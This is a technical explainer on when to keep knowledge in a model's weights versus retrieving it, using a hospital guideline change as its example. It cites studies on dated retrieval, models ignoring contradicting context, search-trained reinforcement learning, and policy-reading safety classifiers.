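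Ranking by date helps only if newer means more valid. If the guideline recommending drug B is still current after five years, its date adds almost nothing to its score under Chronos's formula, and a loosely related leaflet from last week could outrank it. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem for 16 Chinese statutes by storing every version of each article with the dates it was in force. The software works out the date a question concerns, removes articles that were not in force on that date, then ranks the rest. For an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, it returned the old Inheritance Law instead of the 2021 Civil Code, which would have led to the opposite result.

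The hospital could do the same by giving the old guideline an end date in March. The system would then retrieve only drug B for a question about today's patient, and only drug A for a question about January. Someone would still have to enter the dates correctly and add an end date to any leaflet that quotes the old guideline.

### When the prompt contradicts the weights

A model may give the answer it learned in training even when the right passage is in its prompt. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that instruction tuning, which is SFT on general requests and answers, at first reduces this problem and then worsens it. They gave Llama 2 7B passages that contradicted well-known facts. The share of answers that followed the passage rose from 30% to 60% early in tuning, then fell to about 35%, while scores on standard tests kept improving. Telling the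 model to prioritise the passage did not prevent the fall.

They propose that the cause lies in the training examples. Suppose a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument Emmy played. The model can answer only by using the passage. If the passage is about Einstein, the model can also answer from memory. Early in training, examples like Emmy's have the higher loss, so they dominate the gradient and the model learns to use the passage. After that, examples like Einstein's dominate, and the model can reduce their loss further by relying on memory.

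Thousands of training prompts containing guidelines could therefore teach the hospital supplier's model to ignore guidelines, if it has already learned what they recommend. Goyal and colleagues tried selecting better examples and adding passages with altered facts, but neither helped much. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that examples that depend on the prompt were rare in three common datasets, and that marking them with an indicator during training improved the model's use of supplied text.

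Later work suggests that how a passage presents a fact matters a great deal. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on false claims, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The table shows how often each model followed these claims.

| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Full passage, base | Full passage, tuned |
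|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

It is reasonable for a model not to accept a bare claim that Messi plays basketball, so the drop on single sentences isn't purely a fault. But a model trained on text recommending drug A may treat a note reading "First-line: drug B" the same way. The hospital would do better to retrieve the whole recommendation, with its date and the reason for the change.

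Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* that the problem persists with long documents. They took questions about scientific papers, changed the one fact that determined each answer, and asked again. The last column below shows how often a model kept its original answer after the change, among the questions it had first answered correctly. The student was Qwen3-4B.

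| Training | Accuracy, original paper | Accuracy, changed paper | Kept the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| SFT on answers | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| SFT on a teacher's reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Distillation on paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |

Every kind of training improved accuracy on the original papers and made the model less responsive to a change in them. An ordinary test would have shown only the improvement. Distillation had the strongest effect where the model had favoured the original answer before training. It added about 20 points to the last column for the quarter of cases where that preference was strongest, and about 5 for the quarter where it was weakest. The preference for Drug A would be among the strong ones, because years of web pages support it.

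The last row shows a partial fix. Each training question came with two versions of the paper that supported different answers, so the model could not get both right from memory. The supplier could do the same by pairing the real guideline with a copy that recommends a different drug, and training the model to follow whichever one is in the prompt. The same pairs also make a good test, because an assistant that still recommends drug B when the guideline in the prompt recommends drug C isn't using the guideline.

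### Training a model to search

Retrieval leaves the model's weights alone, but training can improve how a model uses it. *Search-R1* (2025) was an influential early example of teaching this with reinforcement learning. The model writes a query between special markers, the software runs the search and adds the results to the prompt, and the model then reasons, searches again or answers. Two models trained this way showed average relative improvements of 41% and 20% over retrieval baselines. Reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers. SFT can also teach a model to search this way, but *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that it often depends on high-quality demonstrations, which are hard to produce in large numbers.

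The reward usually depends on the final answer, and the loss excludes the retrieved text because the model did not write it. The model therefore practises choosing queries and using results, with little pressure to memorise the documents. This helps when guidelines change, because a good query for the first-line treatment still works after the treatment changes.

A common failure is to stop searching too early. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, address it with a method called SARL. After the model answers, it reviews its own search in a fresh prompt, lists what the question requires and judges whether the evidence covers it. If not, it goes back to searching. The reward is

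$$R = r_{\text{final}} \times 0.8^{\,n-1} + 0.5\, r_{\text{assess}}$$

where $r_{\text{final}}$ is the reward for the final answer and $n$ is the number of reviews. The review reward $r_{\text{assess}}$ is 1 if the answer ends up correct, −0.1 if it stays wrong and −2 if a correct answer becomes wrong. The factor of 0.8 discourages repeated reviews, so the model learns to search thoroughly the first time, and it needs no reviews after training.

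| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 25.1% | 52.3% | 26.5% | 19.0% |
| Plain retrieval | 43.3% | 11.4% | 13.6% | 14.7% |
| Search-R1 | 45.9% | 71.1% | 48.4% | 34.2% |
| SARL | 50.8% | 76.2% | 61.4% | 42.9% |

All of these used versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Plain retrieval did far worse than no retrieval on TriviaQA, but only the model without retrieval was instruction-tuned, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The two trained methods are easier to compare, and SARL's largest gains over Search-R1 came on questions that required several searches.

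Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a model to put dates in its queries, without showing it how to phrase them. Their 7-billion-parameter model, LegalSearch-R1, wrote 502 and 537 dated queries on two sets of legal tasks, while comparable search models wrote between 97 and 227. When asked to recite a statute as it stood in a given year, it scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the true text, against 63.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2 working from memory. Most of that lead probably comes from being able to consult the dated statutes. On the other six tasks, LegalSearch-R1 averaged 49.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 48.4, which is still a good result for a much smaller model.

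Teaching a model to prefer a date-stamped source over its memory requires training questions on which the two disagree. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied a simple version of this problem with small models in a puzzle world. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. Reinforcement learning taught the models to switch tools when needed if they already tried the hammer often enough. When the switch was rare in their earlier training, reinforcement learning made it rarer. The best predictor of whether a model would learn to switch was the number of groups of attempts in which it switched and won at least once. About 35 such groups gave an even chance of learning.

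Suppose the hospital's model follows a contradicting guideline in 5% of attempts, and training makes five attempts per question. About 23% of the questions with a contradiction will produce at least one success. In a set of 1,000 training questions, that gives about five successful groups if 2% of the questions contain a contradiction, and about 113 if half do. The threshold of 35 comes from the puzzle models and varied with their size and training settings, but the advice to include many contradictions should still apply to the hospital's model. A few SFT examples of following the guideline could also raise the 5% rate.

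Training needs to reward admitting a gap more than giving a wrong answer. If a wrong answer and "the guideline doesn't cover this" both earn zero, the model loses nothing by guessing. If a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-c$, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 80% for $c = 4$. The training data must also include questions whose evidence is missing. When Xu and colleagues deleted the relevant passage, their model correctly declined to answer 22.0% of the time before distillation and only 14.4% afterwards.

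### Rules as documents

Rules about behaviour can also stay outside the weights. If the rule for answering nurses' questions about doses is in the prompt, someone can edit it there instead of searching for old training examples and comparisons.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models, with about 20 and 120 billion weights, that classify messages according to a policy the developer supplies when the model is run. OpenAI fine-tuned them to interpret policies in general, so a developer can change the policy without retraining. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports a test in which the models were given several policies at once and a message counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all of them. Both models did better than gpt-5-thinking, a much more general model.

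TechInformed reports that, according to OpenAI, classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can do better on some complex risks than a model that reads a written policy each time, and that such a model can be too slow and need too much computing to check every message. A hospital might use a small trained classifier for a stable rule, such as detecting messages about self-harm, and a written policy for rules it expects to revise. It should check that reversing the written policy also reverses the model's decisions, since the model could follow its trained idea of a sensible rule instead of the one in its prompt.

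### What is still worth keeping in the weights

A model needs some knowledge of a field to search for the right information. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the question was which company's rising share price made Elon Musk lose the title of richest person. Retrieval found that Larry Ellison had taken the title and that Oracle's shares had surged the same day. The fact connecting them, that Ellison co-founded Oracle, came from the model's weights. Similarly, a doctor may mention a patient's kidney disease and ask only which drug to use. An assistant with the knowledge that kidney disease can affect doses may also search for the dosing passage, while one without it has no basis for that search.

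Making a model rely more on its prompt can therefore backfire. *Task Matters* (2025) found that doing so can help some tasks but harm others in which the model should rely mainly on its own knowledge.

Speed is another reason, because retrieved passages make the prompt longer and every extra search adds a delay. Lee and colleagues allowed up to 32 turns per question, which would be too slow for a doctor who needs a simple definition.

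Privacy can favour either approach. LegalSearch-R1 sends some queries to an outside web search service, and a hospital that did this could reveal details about a patient. Keeping knowledge in the weights of a local model avoids this risk, but so does searching a local collection of documents. The hospital can also control who reads which documents, whereas anyone who can question a model may be able to extract what it has memorised.

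Training is best suited to facts that change slowly and that the model needs to understand a question, such as anatomy, drug classes and the meaning of clinical abbreviations. The first-line drug can stay in the guideline. After this training, the supplier should test the assistant with retrieval switched on.
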